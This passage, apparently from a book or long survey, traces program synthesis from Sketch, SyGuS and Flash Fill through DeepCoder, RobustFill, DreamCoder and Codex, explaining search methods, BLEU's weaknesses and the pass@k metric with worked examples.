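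When Sketch finishes, its program agrees with the specification on every input of the stated size, which is as strong as a proof for that size only. The Karatsuba program works for numbers of any length, but Sketch had verified it only up to 12 bits, and the programmer would have to prove the rest. The specification also has to be right. Writing it as a simple program is easier than writing it in logic, but this requires already having a solution to the problem, even if it is slow. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) extended the approach to programs whose parts run at the same time, where an obvious version is often easy to write and a fast one very hard.

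### A standard form for synthesis problems

By 2013 many research groups were building synthesizers of this kind, each with its own input language, so nobody could compare them. Alur and colleagues therefore defined a common problem, syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS. A SyGuS problem has three parts:

- a background theory, such as integer arithmetic, which fixes what the symbols mean
- a formula that the unknown function must satisfy for all inputs
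- a grammar that defines which expressions the solver may use

The solver must find an expression that the grammar allows and that makes the formula true for all inputs. Filling the holes in a sketch is one such problem, and finding a short program that fits a set of examples is another.

The grammar narrows the search, but it can also express requirements other than correctness. Alur, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Search-based Program Synthesis*, give the example of averaging two 32-bit numbers, whose sum can be too large for 32 bits. The specification avoids this by converting the numbers to 64 bits, but the grammar leaves out that conversion, so the solver has to find another way. One solution is to take the bits the two numbers have in common and add half the value of the bits in which they differ.

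Alur and colleagues used the common format to compare three generators on the same problems. The first enumerated expressions in order of size, as in the example of the maximum. The second started from a random expression and kept changing parts of it, favouring changes that satisfied more of the collected inputs. The third used an SMT solver for the whole search. Enumeration beat random search on all but two benchmarks, and the SMT-based generator failed on 29 of 57 bit-manipulation problems. All three were rough prototypes, though, and Sketch, with its carefully tuned solver, failed on only 11 of the same 57.

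An annual competition for program synthesis solvers began in 2014. That year, every solver could generate a program to find the maximum of two numbers, but only one could do so for three numbers and none could for four. By 2017 the best solver could do so for 21 numbers, although it took 35 minutes and produced an expression of size 1,621.

One of the ideas behind this progress was to search for the parts of an expression separately and then combine them. EUSolver, which won the general category in 2017, searches for short expressions that are right on some of the inputs and for tests that separate those inputs. For the maximum of two numbers, it finds that y is right on some inputs and x on the others, and that the test x ≤ y separates the two groups. It then joins the pieces with if-then-else, much as Manna and Waldinger's table joined two cases of a proof.

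Theorem proving also returned more directly in CVC4, an SMT solver that did very well on integer problems. CVC4 carries out the synthesis itself instead of only checking candidates. According to *SyGuS Techniques in the Core of an SMT Solver* (2017), it can either enumerate expressions or use a technique from automated theorem proving that is a complete procedure for some classes of problem.

These solvers remained limited to small expressions, because the search still grows exponentially with size. The standard format did not allow recursive functions, so a SyGuS solver could not have written the sorting program that QA3 found in 1969. *Search-based Program Synthesis* lists the conditions under which the solvers of 2017 did best, including a single unknown function, a complete specification and a restrictive grammar.

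### Asking for examples instead

Most people who could use a small program cannot write a sketch or a formula. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied how such people asked for help in online Excel forums and found that they mostly gave examples. One user wanted to extract phone numbers from lines of mixed text. An expert suggested taking the 12 characters after the first "]", which worked for the first line but not the second. The next suggestion, based on the first hyphen, failed on the third line. The expert finally suggested looking for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, which worked on the whole spreadsheet. Conversations like this could take days. They follow the same loop as CEGIS, with the expert as the generator and the user as the checker.

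Learning programs from examples was already an old idea. Summers, in *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* (1977), showed how to find recursive programs on lists. Suppose the examples turn into, (A) into ((A)), and (A B) into ((A) (B)). Summers's method first writes a separate program for each example, using only operations that take lists apart and put them together. It then compares each program with the next. Here, every program puts the first element in brackets and does to the rest of the list what the previous program did to its whole input. The method turns this pattern into a recursive program:

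bracket(x) = if x is empty then the empty list, otherwise (first(x)) followed by bracket(rest(x))

The method needs little search, but the user has to supply an orderly series of examples of increasing length. It also considers only the shape of the list, not the values in it, so it can reverse a list but cannot sort one.

Gulwani wanted to replace the forum expert. The system would have to answer almost instantly and handle whatever examples a user typed. He built it as an add-in for Excel 2010 called QuickCode, and the technique reached ordinary users as Flash Fill. In a later review, Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described Flash Fill as the field's first mass-market product.

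### Flash Fill's language

Gulwani designed a domain-specific language around the tasks in the forums. A program in this language builds its output by joining pieces, which can be fixed text, parts of the input, or the output of a loop that repeats a pattern, such as collecting all the capital letters in "International Business Machines". A program can also choose between several sequences of pieces depending on the input. To find the month in a date, it can use one sequence if the date contains a slash, another for a dot, and a third for a hyphen.

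The way the language describes positions gives it much of its power. A program can define a position by counting characters from either end, or by the text on both sides of it, such as "the first place where a number begins". The second method lets a program extract a quantity that has no simple pattern but starts at a point that does. Given "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ", a program that copies everything from the first place where a number begins to the end returns "3.6 OZ".

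Gulwani also deliberately excluded "either this or that" choices from patterns and restricted repetition inside them. Without these limits, the system could not quickly list all the patterns that match at a given point in a string.

### Storing every program that fits

For each example, Flash Fill computes the set of all programs without conditions that fit it, apart from some with complicated loops, rather than stopping at the first program that works. This set is far too large to write out. In the example that turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "FreeHafer, N.", the output has 13 characters and can be cut into pieces in 4,096 ways, and there may be hundreds of ways to produce each piece.

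But those 4,096 ways all use the same 91 pieces, because a string of 13 characters has only 91 stretches of consecutive characters. Flash Fill builds a graph with a point before the first character, a point after the last, and one between each pair of neighbouring characters. An arrow runs from each point to every later point, labelled with all the expressions that produce the text in between. Any path from the first point to the last is a complete program.

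The labels are also compact because the system can describe the start and end of a copied stretch of text independently. If there are 50 ways to describe each, it stores 100 descriptions to represent 2,500 expressions.

When the user gives another example, Flash Fill builds a second graph and intersects it with the first, keeping only what the two share. If nothing is left, no single recipe fits both examples. Flash Fill then puts the examples in separate groups and looks for a test on the input that tells the groups apart.

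In machine learning, a version space is the set of all hypotheses that fit the data. A version-space algebra is a set of rules for building such sets from smaller ones and combining them without listing their members. Gulwani thought that the SAT and SMT solvers in other synthesizers might be too slow for a user waiting at a spreadsheet. His version-space algebra took less than a tenth of a second on average.

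### How the ranking decides

With so many programs to choose from, Flash Fill needs a way to pick one. Two of the programs that fit the example "Nancy FreeHafer" differ only in where they start copying the surname:

- Program A copies everything after the first space.
- Program B copies everything from the seventh character on.

Both then add a comma, a space, the first letter of the input and a full stop. They give the same result for Nancy FreeHafer but not for the next two people on the list.

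| Input | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy FreeHafer | FreeHafer, N. | FreeHafer, N. |
| Andrew Cencini | Cencini, A. | Cencini, A. (with an extra space in front) |
| Jan Kotas | Kotas, J. | tas, J. |

The preference for A comes from a rule Gulwani wrote into the system, not from the example. The rule ranks positions defined by the surrounding text above positions defined by counting characters. Other rules favour programs with fewer pieces, broad classes of characters over narrow ones, and copying text from the input over inserting it as a constant. Gulwani based the rules on the principle that the simplest explanation is usually right. He admitted that some choices were subjective but said they had worked well.

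The rules can conflict. Another program copies the surname and then adds the fixed text ", N.". Having two pieces instead of four counts in its favour, but treating the N as a constant counts against it, because the letter occurs in the input. A second example, with "Cencini, A." as the output, resolves the conflict because the fixed text no longer fits.

Even good examples can fit more than one program. A program that copies the last word of the name gives the same results as program A for all three people in the table. For "Mary Ann Smith", though, it gives "Smith, M.", while program A gives "Ann Smith, M.". Gulwani's add-in could detect such cases by running all the stored programs on every row. If their results differed, it filled in the top-ranked answer and highlighted the cell for the user to check.

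Gulwani tested the add-in on more than 100 tasks from the forums and from the Excel team. If the user started with one example of each format in the data, a single round was usually enough. No task took more than four rounds or ten examples. The add-in found the right program for every task that its language could express, but the language could not express several tasks, such as turning a date into a day of the week.

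A colleague, Ben Zorn, used it to pick out visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures". The language had no way to search for that word, but the results were correct. Gulwani examined the program and found that it selected addresses with six slashes, which happened to be exactly the ones in that folder. This did no harm on a fixed list that Zorn could check, but on new addresses the program would also have selected any page at the same depth in a different folder.

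Flash Fill guarantees only that its program reproduces the examples, not that it handles the other rows correctly. Sketch's guarantee covers every input of the given size, but only because the programmer supplies a complete specification. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, inductive synthesis needs no axioms and can work from partial specifications, but it often gives weaker guarantees than deduction. This tradeoff was reasonable for Flash Fill because users could see the results and correct them.

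### Why the approach did not spread to general software

Each new kind of task needed a new language. Flash Fill's language could rearrange the text in a cell but could not change the layout of a table. *Spreadsheet Table Transformations from Examples* (2011) introduced a separate language for layout changes, TableProg, with its own algorithm. Looking up a price in another table required another extension. In each case, researchers had to study what users wanted, choose suitable operations and work out how to search them efficiently. That work is worth doing for a task that millions of people share, but most software consists of tasks specific to one organisation or program.

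Merging everything into one large language would not have solved this. Gulwani pointed out that a richer language helps people with complicated tasks but makes simple ones harder, because more programs fit the same examples, so the user has to supply more examples.

The compact graph also depends on the pieces of the output string being independent. The program that produces "FreeHafer" has no effect on the one that produces "N", so Flash Fill can solve for each piece separately. In an ordinary program, later lines use variables that earlier lines changed, and the final output seldom shows the intermediate values. The search then has to consider whole sequences of steps together, and it becomes exponential again.

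Examples are a poor way to specify larger programs. A few inputs and outputs could not describe a payroll system, and a user could not check the results by glancing down a column. Sketch avoids this problem by requiring a complete reference program, but no such program exists for most new software. The programmer must also already know roughly what the solution looks like.

Ranking was the hardest part to extend by hand. Gulwani could write sensible rules for strings because there are only a few kinds of piece and it is fairly clear which are more natural. In a general-purpose language, judging which of many possible programs a person probably meant depends on many conventions, such as how variables are named and how files are usually read. Later systems learned these preferences from data.

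## Neural networks join the search: DeepCoder and RobustFill

Flash Fill ranked programs using rules that Gulwani had written. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers trained neural networks to learn from data which programs to prefer. Some networks predicted which operations a program was likely to contain, and an ordinary search tried those first. Others wrote the whole program, one token at a time, and could also start from a description in English.

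### DeepCoder predicts the parts of a program

*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) defines a small language for lists of integers. A program is a sequence of function calls, each of which works on the input or on an earlier result. Ten of the 15 functions, such as sort, reverse and sum, work without a helper. The other five need one of 19 helpers, such as "multiply by 4" or "is negative". For example, map applies a helper to every element, and filter keeps the elements that pass a helper's test. Programs cannot contain explicit loops, although functions like sort loop internally.

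One program in this language keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the order. It turns the input −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 into −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. Someone who saw only the two lists could guess most of the program, because the outputs are all negative, all divisible by 4 and in decreasing order. DeepCoder's network learns to detect such clues. It takes five input-output examples of the same program and returns 34 probabilities, one for each function and helper.

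A 2013 system had also used clues to guide a search, but its designers wrote the clues by hand and had only 280 training examples. To generate their training data, Balog and colleagues listed the programs in the language, threw out those with a pointless step or a shorter equivalent, worked out which inputs each remaining program could handle, and ran it on some of those inputs. This method can produce as many training examples as needed, each with the correct answer.

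The predictions worked best with a method called "sort and add", which begins the search with only the most probable functions. If no combination of them fits all the examples, it adds the next most probable function and starts again.

To see why this helps, suppose that a program has five steps and the search chooses one of C items at each step, giving C⁵ combinations. With all 34 items, there are about 45 million. If the network ranks everything the program needs among its top eight, the successful search covers at most 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Including the failed searches before it brings the total to 61,776, still over 700 times fewer than 45 million. But if the network ranks a necessary item last, the repeated searches add up to about 281 million combinations, six times as many as using every item from the start.

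The real numbers are larger, about 2 million programs of length three and 10 billion of length five, because each step must also specify which earlier results to use. Balog and colleagues measured how long several search methods took to solve a given share of 500 test tasks of length three. Without the network, each method relied only on each function's overall frequency.

| Search method | Share solved | Without the network | With the network | Speed-up |
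|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 60% | 314 ms | 110 ms | 2.9 times |
| Sort and add | 60% | 861 ms | 27 ms | 32 times |
| λ², a synthesizer for functional programs | 60% | 84 s | 13.5 s | 6 times |
| Sketch | 20% | Over 1,000 s | 2.1 s | Over 467 times |

Depth-first search gained the least. It tries every continuation of one first function before moving to the next, so a wrong first choice wastes a lot of time, and the network predicts only whether a function occurs, not where. In a harder test, a network trained on programs of length four still gave large speed-ups in the search for programs of length five. Without the network, even sort-and-add search twice exceeded the limit of 10,000 seconds.

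DeepCoder's search runs every candidate program on the examples, so a mistake by the network slows the search but cannot make it return a program that fails an example. Like Flash Fill, DeepCoder therefore guarantees only that the program it returns works on the given examples.

DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems from programming competition websites, such as finding the lowest total price of k paintings (sort the prices, take the first k and add them up). Its language could not express solutions to most competition problems. Balog and colleagues also noted that their examples contained integers as large as 256, which probably reveal more about the program than the small numbers people tend to use.

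### RobustFill writes the program itself

Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write the whole program, but it was competitive with the other methods only on programs of one or two steps. A year later, *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach could work for the spreadsheet tasks that Flash Fill handles.

RobustFill is a sequence-to-sequence model, a design borrowed from machine translation. It uses recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a fixed-size list of numbers as memory. One network reads the input and another produces the output. A single list of numbers cannot hold every detail of a long input, so the second network also uses attention, which lets it draw on any position in the input at each step. Attention raised accuracy on real tasks from 56 to 86 per cent.

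The model reads each example character by character. It runs a copy of the program-writing network for each example and combines their results before choosing each token. The programs have no conditions or loops and are written in a string language similar to Flash Fill's. Each program joins up to ten pieces, chosen from about 30 million possible ones.

Only a few hundred real tasks were available, so Devlin and colleagues trained the model on 256 million random programs, with four input-output examples for each. The inputs were mostly meaningless strings, not names or dates. Training took about a day on two graphics processors.

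They then tested it on 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets. For each task, the model received four examples and had to produce the exact output for six more. At each step it kept the 1,000 most probable partial programs, a technique called beam search, and dropped any whose output disagreed with the examples. It then ran the finished programs and returned the most probable one that fitted the examples. It solved 92 per cent of the tasks, compared with 34 per cent for the best earlier neural system. Excel's own Flash Fill also scored 92 per cent, but its developers had used these tasks to build it.

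Much of this success came from running the programs on the examples. The model's single most probable program fitted the four examples only about half the time. Devlin and colleagues also trained a network to produce the missing output text directly, without writing a program. It solved 53 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for a comparable model that wrote programs. Without a program to run on the examples, it could not reject bad guesses.

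### Examples with typing errors

Flash Fill looks for programs that reproduce the examples exactly, so a single typing error can make it fail. If a user types "Smith, Jhn" as the output for "john Smith", no sensible program fits. When Devlin and colleagues added errors to the test examples, one or two wrong characters made Excel's Flash Fill almost useless. RobustFill's score fell by only about two percentage points for each wrong character. In their main comparison on examples with errors, RobustFill scored 80 per cent and Excel scored 6.

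To do this, Devlin and colleagues put random errors into the training examples and replaced the exact check with a count of differing characters, choosing the program whose outputs came closest to the examples. Because of the second change, the chosen program is no longer guaranteed to reproduce what the user typed, and the system cannot tell a typing error from a deliberate exception.

A search without a neural network can make the same trade-off. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a method by Handa and Rinard that searches for the program with the lowest penalty for disagreeing with the examples. The paper also says that neural synthesizers generally handle errors better than symbolic ones, but that purely neural ones cannot guarantee a correct program.

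### From English to code

In *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation* (2016), Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues used a similar network to turn English into Python and Java. They needed descriptions paired with code, and found them in trading card games. Each card has a name, a cost and a sentence or two explaining its effect. Volunteers had written open-source versions of the games in which every card is a short piece of code, so the card serves as the game designer's specification for the programmer.

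The code for a card must contain the card's name, which may never have appeared in the training data. Ling and colleagues therefore built a model that could, at each point, either generate a character or copy a word or number from the card. Without copying, the model did not produce correct code for any card.

With copying, the model exactly reproduced the reference code for three of the 66 test cards (4.5 per cent) from the game Hearthstone. One was "Madder Bomber", which differs from a card in the training data, "Mad Bomber", mainly in dealing 6 damage instead of 3. For cards with unfamiliar effects, the model usually wrote code for some other effect. It did much better on single lines of Python from Django, a framework for building websites, matching the reference for 62.3 per cent of them.

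Nothing in this model ensured that its output was valid Python. Yin and Neubig (2017), in *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation*, solved that problem by generating a syntax tree, the structure that a compiler builds when it reads a program. For the request "sort my_list in descending order", the model proceeds roughly like this:

1. It applies the grammar rule for a function call, which creates slots for the function, its arguments and its named options.
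2. It fills the function slot with "sorted".
3. It copies "my_list" from the request into the argument slot.
4. It adds the option "reverse" with the value "True".

A standard tool then converts the tree into the text sorted(my_list, reverse=True). At each step, the model can choose only among the rules that the grammar allows, so the finished program is always well formed. A rival model, Seq2Tree, also generated trees but had to learn the grammar from examples. Its output was ungrammatical for 21.2 per cent of the Hearthstone cards and 10.9 per cent of the Django lines. According to *Towards Full-line Code Completion with Neural Language Models* (2020), Yin and Neubig later extended their approach to other languages, including the database language SQL, in a system called tranX.

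Yin and Neubig's model matched the reference code for 16.2 per cent of the Hearthstone cards and 71.6 per cent of the Django lines. Most of the remaining errors were in meaning, which a grammar does not cover. For the card "Brawl", which destroys all the creatures in play except one chosen at random, the model wrote grammatical code that destroyed every creature. Yin and Neubig examined 50 of the cards the model had failed on, and in every case the code carried out only part of the card's effect.

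DeepCoder and RobustFill could have caught many errors like this by running the code on the examples that specified the task. English descriptions are far more convenient specifications, but they contain no examples to test the code against, so the models that accepted them had no check on what the program did.

### Why textual overlap was a poor score

Researchers had the same difficulty when they graded the models. An exact match with the reference code is a strict test, since there are many ways to write a correct program. Most papers therefore also reported BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how much of the output's wording also occurs in a reference text:

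BLEU = B × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^¼

Here P₁ is the share of the output's tokens that also occur in the reference, P₂ is the share of its two-token sequences that do, and P₃ and P₄ are the same for three- and four-token sequences. B is a penalty for output that is shorter than the reference. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the reference is "return x if x >= y else y". The next table compares two possible answers.

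| Output | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | BLEU | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return x if x <= y else y | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.5 | No, it returns the smaller number |
| return max(x, y) | 3/7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The wrong program differs from the reference by one symbol and receives half the maximum score, while the correct program scores zero because it shares no two neighbouring tokens with the reference.

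Real results showed the same weakness. Ling and colleagues included a baseline that returned the code of the most similar card in the training data.

| System | Hearthstone, exact | Hearthstone, BLEU | Django, exact | Django, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the most similar example | 0% | 62.5 | 14.7% | 18.6 |
| Ling and colleagues | 4.5% | 65.6 | 62.3% | 77.6 |
| Yin and Neubig | 16.2% | 75.8 | 71.6% | 84.5 |

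Because the code for most cards looks alike, copying another card's code scored 62.5 without getting a single card exactly right. Ling and colleagues acknowledged that both scores were flawed. Running the code would have been better, but was hard for cards whose effects depend on chance or on the state of the game. Exact matching was fairer than it sounds, at least on these tasks. Yin and Neubig checked 150 outputs that it had marked wrong and found only about 2 per cent equivalent to the reference.

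*Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran et al., 2019) compared BLEU with a developer's judgement of code that several systems had translated from Java to C#. The correlation was 0.583, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One translation scored 0.673 although a misplaced bracket stopped it from compiling. BLEU also largely ignores the order of longer blocks, so a program that closes a file before reading it can score the same as one that reads it first.

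BLEU could still detect large differences between models. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) asked developers to rate generated code and found that a gap of two points was enough to identify the better model on Hearthstone, where all the code has the same rigid structure. On more varied one-line Python programs, none of the six scores they studied was reliable for gaps of less than five points, though papers had been claiming progress on smaller gaps.

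By 2020, some researchers had switched to grading code by running it. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) tested translations between C++, Java and Python with unit tests, which are small checks of a function's behaviour. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported that a model's wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than its correct ones. The problem has persisted as models improved. In *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a study of code translation, programs that scored above 0.9 often failed a check of their behaviour, while programs that scored below 0.7 often passed.

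### Too little real data, and too much of the artificial kind

The models that generated code from English had very few examples to learn from. The Hearthstone collection had 533 training cards, all variations on the same short class, and a model cannot learn much about programming in general from those. Django had 16,000 training lines, but someone had to write an English description of each one.

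Researchers could generate unlimited artificial data, but models trained on it also learned the biases of the program that generated it. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) studied a model for Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. The model solved 73.5 per cent of its usual test tasks. When Shin and colleagues kept the same programs but generated the example grids differently, accuracy fell to 27.9 per cent. Accuracy was 0.64 per cent on programs with one loop inside another, which were rare in the training data.

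The model did surprisingly badly on the easiest programs. It was right 16 per cent of the time on programs with a single action, such as "turn left", but 73 per cent of the time on programs with eight. Every training program had contained at least two actions, including at least one "move".

Training on more varied grids raised accuracy by over 40 percentage points on each of a dozen specialised test sets. But someone has to decide what to vary, and Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, found that models trained on data varied in one way still failed on data varied in another. They also noticed that the examples people made up for DeepCoder's language contained small positive numbers far more often than the artificial data did.

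RobustFill is the main counterevidence, since it learned from random strings and still solved 92 per cent of real tasks. Devlin and colleagues argued that it had learned what the functions in its language do, not the quirks of its training data. That language has no loops or conditions, which probably made this easier. The earlier neural system for the same kind of task had also trained on random programs, but Suh and Timen report that it scored 97 per cent on artificial tasks and 38 per cent on a set of 238 real ones.

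### DreamCoder learns its own language

DeepCoder and RobustFill still depended on a language that a person had designed for the task. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, tried to make the system learn the language as well. DreamCoder starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, usually 100 to 200, and repeats three phases:

- **Wake:** it searches for programs that solve the tasks, with a neural network to guide the search.
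- **Abstraction:** it looks for patterns that recur in its solutions and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions.
- **Dreaming:** it makes up new tasks by running random programs built from the library, solves them, and trains the network on these and on its earlier solutions.

In the abstraction phase, a pattern is useful if it reduces the total length of the library and all the solutions. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number look different when written with basic operations. DreamCoder searches about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting them and finds that both apply an operation to each element, which is the "map" function built into DeepCoder. It can do this in minutes because it stores the rewritings in a compact shared form that builds on the version-space algebras behind Flash Fill.

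New functions then become parts of later ones. On list tasks, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest element and the nth largest. With that, it could sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program needs five function calls in the learned language and 32 in the original one. DreamCoder found the short version in under ten minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding the long one by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

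They explain the gain with almost the same formula as in the count for DeepCoder. The difficulty of a search is roughly its breadth (the number of likely choices at each step) raised to the power of its depth (the number of steps). The library reduces the depth but adds functions to choose from, and the network makes up for this by ruling most of them out.

On 108 text-editing problems from the 2017 synthesis competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. Under the competition's looser limits it solved 84.3 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for CVC4, the best solver that year. CVC4 had also received a hand-picked set of operations for each problem, while DreamCoder used one library for all of them.

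DreamCoder's programs were still short, and it had to learn each subject separately, which typically took a day on 20 to 100 processors. When Ellis and colleagues gave it only the basic operations of LISP from 1959, it took about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises. In the process, it reinvented functions that LISP programmers already had. Public code repositories were full of such functions, and later language models learned directly from that code.

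## A language model trained on public code: Codex

The models of the 2010s that turned English into code learned from only small sets of annotated examples. In 2021, OpenAI trained a language model called Codex on 159 gigabytes of unannotated Python from public repositories. Codex could write short functions in a general-purpose language from a sentence or two of English. A version of it powered GitHub Copilot, which brought code generation into programmers' everyday editors.

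### Code is more predictable than English

The idea that a model of text might be useful for code is older than the neural networks that made it work. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, started from the conjecture that programmers, like speakers of English, mostly repeat themselves. They tested it with n-gram models, which predict the next token by counting. A 4-gram model looks at the last three tokens and calculates:

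p(a₄ | a₁a₂a₃) = count(a₁a₂a₃a₄) / count(a₁a₂a₃ followed by anything)

If a programmer has typed "for(i=0;i<10", for example, the code that usually comes next is ";i++){".

Hindle and colleagues measured predictability by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token in a text of n tokens that the model has not seen before:

H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a cross-entropy of 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options. A cross-entropy of 8 bits is equivalent to choosing among 256. For English, the best n-gram models had a cross-entropy of just under 8 bits. For ten Java projects, cross-entropy was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits.

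Hindle and colleagues tested whether the models had learned more than Java's grammar, which is much simpler than that of English. They trained a model on each project and tested it on the other nine. Every model predicted the other projects less well than unseen code from its own project, although the grammar was identical, so the models had also learned each project's own names and habits. Grammar therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between Java and English, though the experiment doesn't show how much of it grammar explains.

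N-gram models improved code completion in Eclipse, a popular editor, but they could use only a few preceding tokens as context. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion possible three-token sequences, most of which never occur in the training data. According to course notes from the University of Virginia, a 6-gram model cannot connect a variable with its declaration 40 lines earlier. A transformer can make that connection if both fit in the text it processes at once.

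### From predicting text to writing functions

Python programmers often begin a function with a docstring, a short description of what the function does, and write the code straight after it. A model that is good at predicting what follows a docstring will therefore tend to produce code that matches the description. For a function named "maximum" with the docstring "Return the larger of x and y", a likely continuation is "return x if x > y else y".

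This removed the shortage of paired descriptions and programs. Millions of programmers had already written such pairs for their own purposes.

Codex's most probable continuation is the kind of code people usually write in that position, which may be wrong or out of date.

### How OpenAI trained Codex

OpenAI's general language model, GPT-3, could already write very simple Python functions from docstrings without being trained specifically for code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* describes how OpenAI built Codex from GPT-3-family models with up to 12 billion parameters.

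In May 2020, the team collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had extremely long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. They then trained Codex on 100 billion tokens. The only notable change for code was to add tokens for runs of spaces, which Python uses to mark program structure. This shortened the token sequences by about 30 per cent.

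The team expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, since the tasks were in English. But a model that started from GPT-3 ended up no better than one trained on code from scratch, although it reached that level faster. They suggested that the collection of code was so large that starting from GPT-3 no longer improved the final result.

### HumanEval grades programs by running them

To test Codex, OpenAI wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming problems. Each problem has a function header, a docstring and hidden unit tests (7.7 on average). The model writes the function body, and its answer counts as correct if it passes every test. Because the generated programs might be harmful, OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer and the network.

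The Codex researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to most published ones. More than ten public repositories held answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

The problems vary greatly in difficulty. Codex had a 90 per cent chance of writing a correct function to add 1 to every number in a list, and a 17 per cent chance of writing one to add up the odd numbers in even positions. It had a 0.5 per cent chance of solving a problem that shows code for encoding a string by rotating each group of three characters and asks for a function to decode it.

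One of the printed problems is to write a function that checks whether a number is prime. Of the eight programs Codex wrote, three were correct. Four others were wrong only in treating 1 as prime, although the docstring gave 1 as an example of a number that is not prime. The eighth contained only a comment of a kind programmers often write, "TODO: implement this function".

### Estimating pass@k

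Since the output is partly random, one attempt per problem is a noisy measure. OpenAI generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and estimated pass@k from those. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate for one problem is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which every program fails. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

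Suppose that 20 of the 200 programs pass. For k = 1, the fraction is 180/200, so pass@1 is 0.10. For k = 10 it is a product of ten terms:

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

So pass@10 is about 0.66. Ten attempts raise the chance of success from one in ten to two in three.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives nearly the same result here, 0.65, but it is biased downwards. The bias is easiest to see when n is small. If someone generates ten programs and one is correct, that group of ten contains a success, but the simpler formula still gives 0.65 instead of 1. OpenAI's version avoids the bias because every group of k programs is a fair trial of k attempts. If each program has a probability p of being correct, each group has a probability of (1 − p)ᵏ of containing only failures, and the average over all the groups has the same expected value.

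### Results by size and number of attempts

Codex models ranged from 12 million to 12 billion parameters. For comparison, about 8 per cent of the training text for GPT-J, an openly available model, was code from GitHub.

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
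| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |

A GPT-3 model of the same size as the largest Codex solved none of the problems on its first attempt.

Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each and 46.8 per cent with ten. If every attempt at every problem had a 28.8 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have solved about 97 per cent. The actual gain was smaller because Codex nearly always solved some problems and almost never solved others.

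More attempts help only if they differ. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. At the higher setting, each program is less reliable, but the programs vary more.

A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 programs is right. OpenAI measured this with Codex-S, a version trained further on standalone functions with tests. Codex-S solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5 per cent when the hidden tests were used to pick the best of 100. Without the tests, choosing the program with the highest average probability per token solved 44.5 per cent. Most of the benefit of repeated attempts depended on having a good way to check the programs. On the hardest contest problems in another benchmark, APPS,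 1,000 attempts solved only about 3 per cent. AlphaCode made real progress on such problems a year later by generating far more programs for each one.

### Long instructions and mixed-up variables

Codex was much worse at combining steps than at carrying out individual ones. OpenAI tested this with docstrings that asked for several simple string operations in a row, drawn from a set of 13, such as converting a string to lower case or removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three.

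This pattern follows Dijkstra's formula for programs with many components, where each component is very unreliable. A human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain ten, since only the length of the task changes.

Codex also made mistakes in matching operations to variables. One docstring specified a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of the four numbers x, y, z and w. Codex wrote a program that added 3 to y and subtracted 4 from x, but returned z × w without using either result. For x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the program returns 12 instead of 16.

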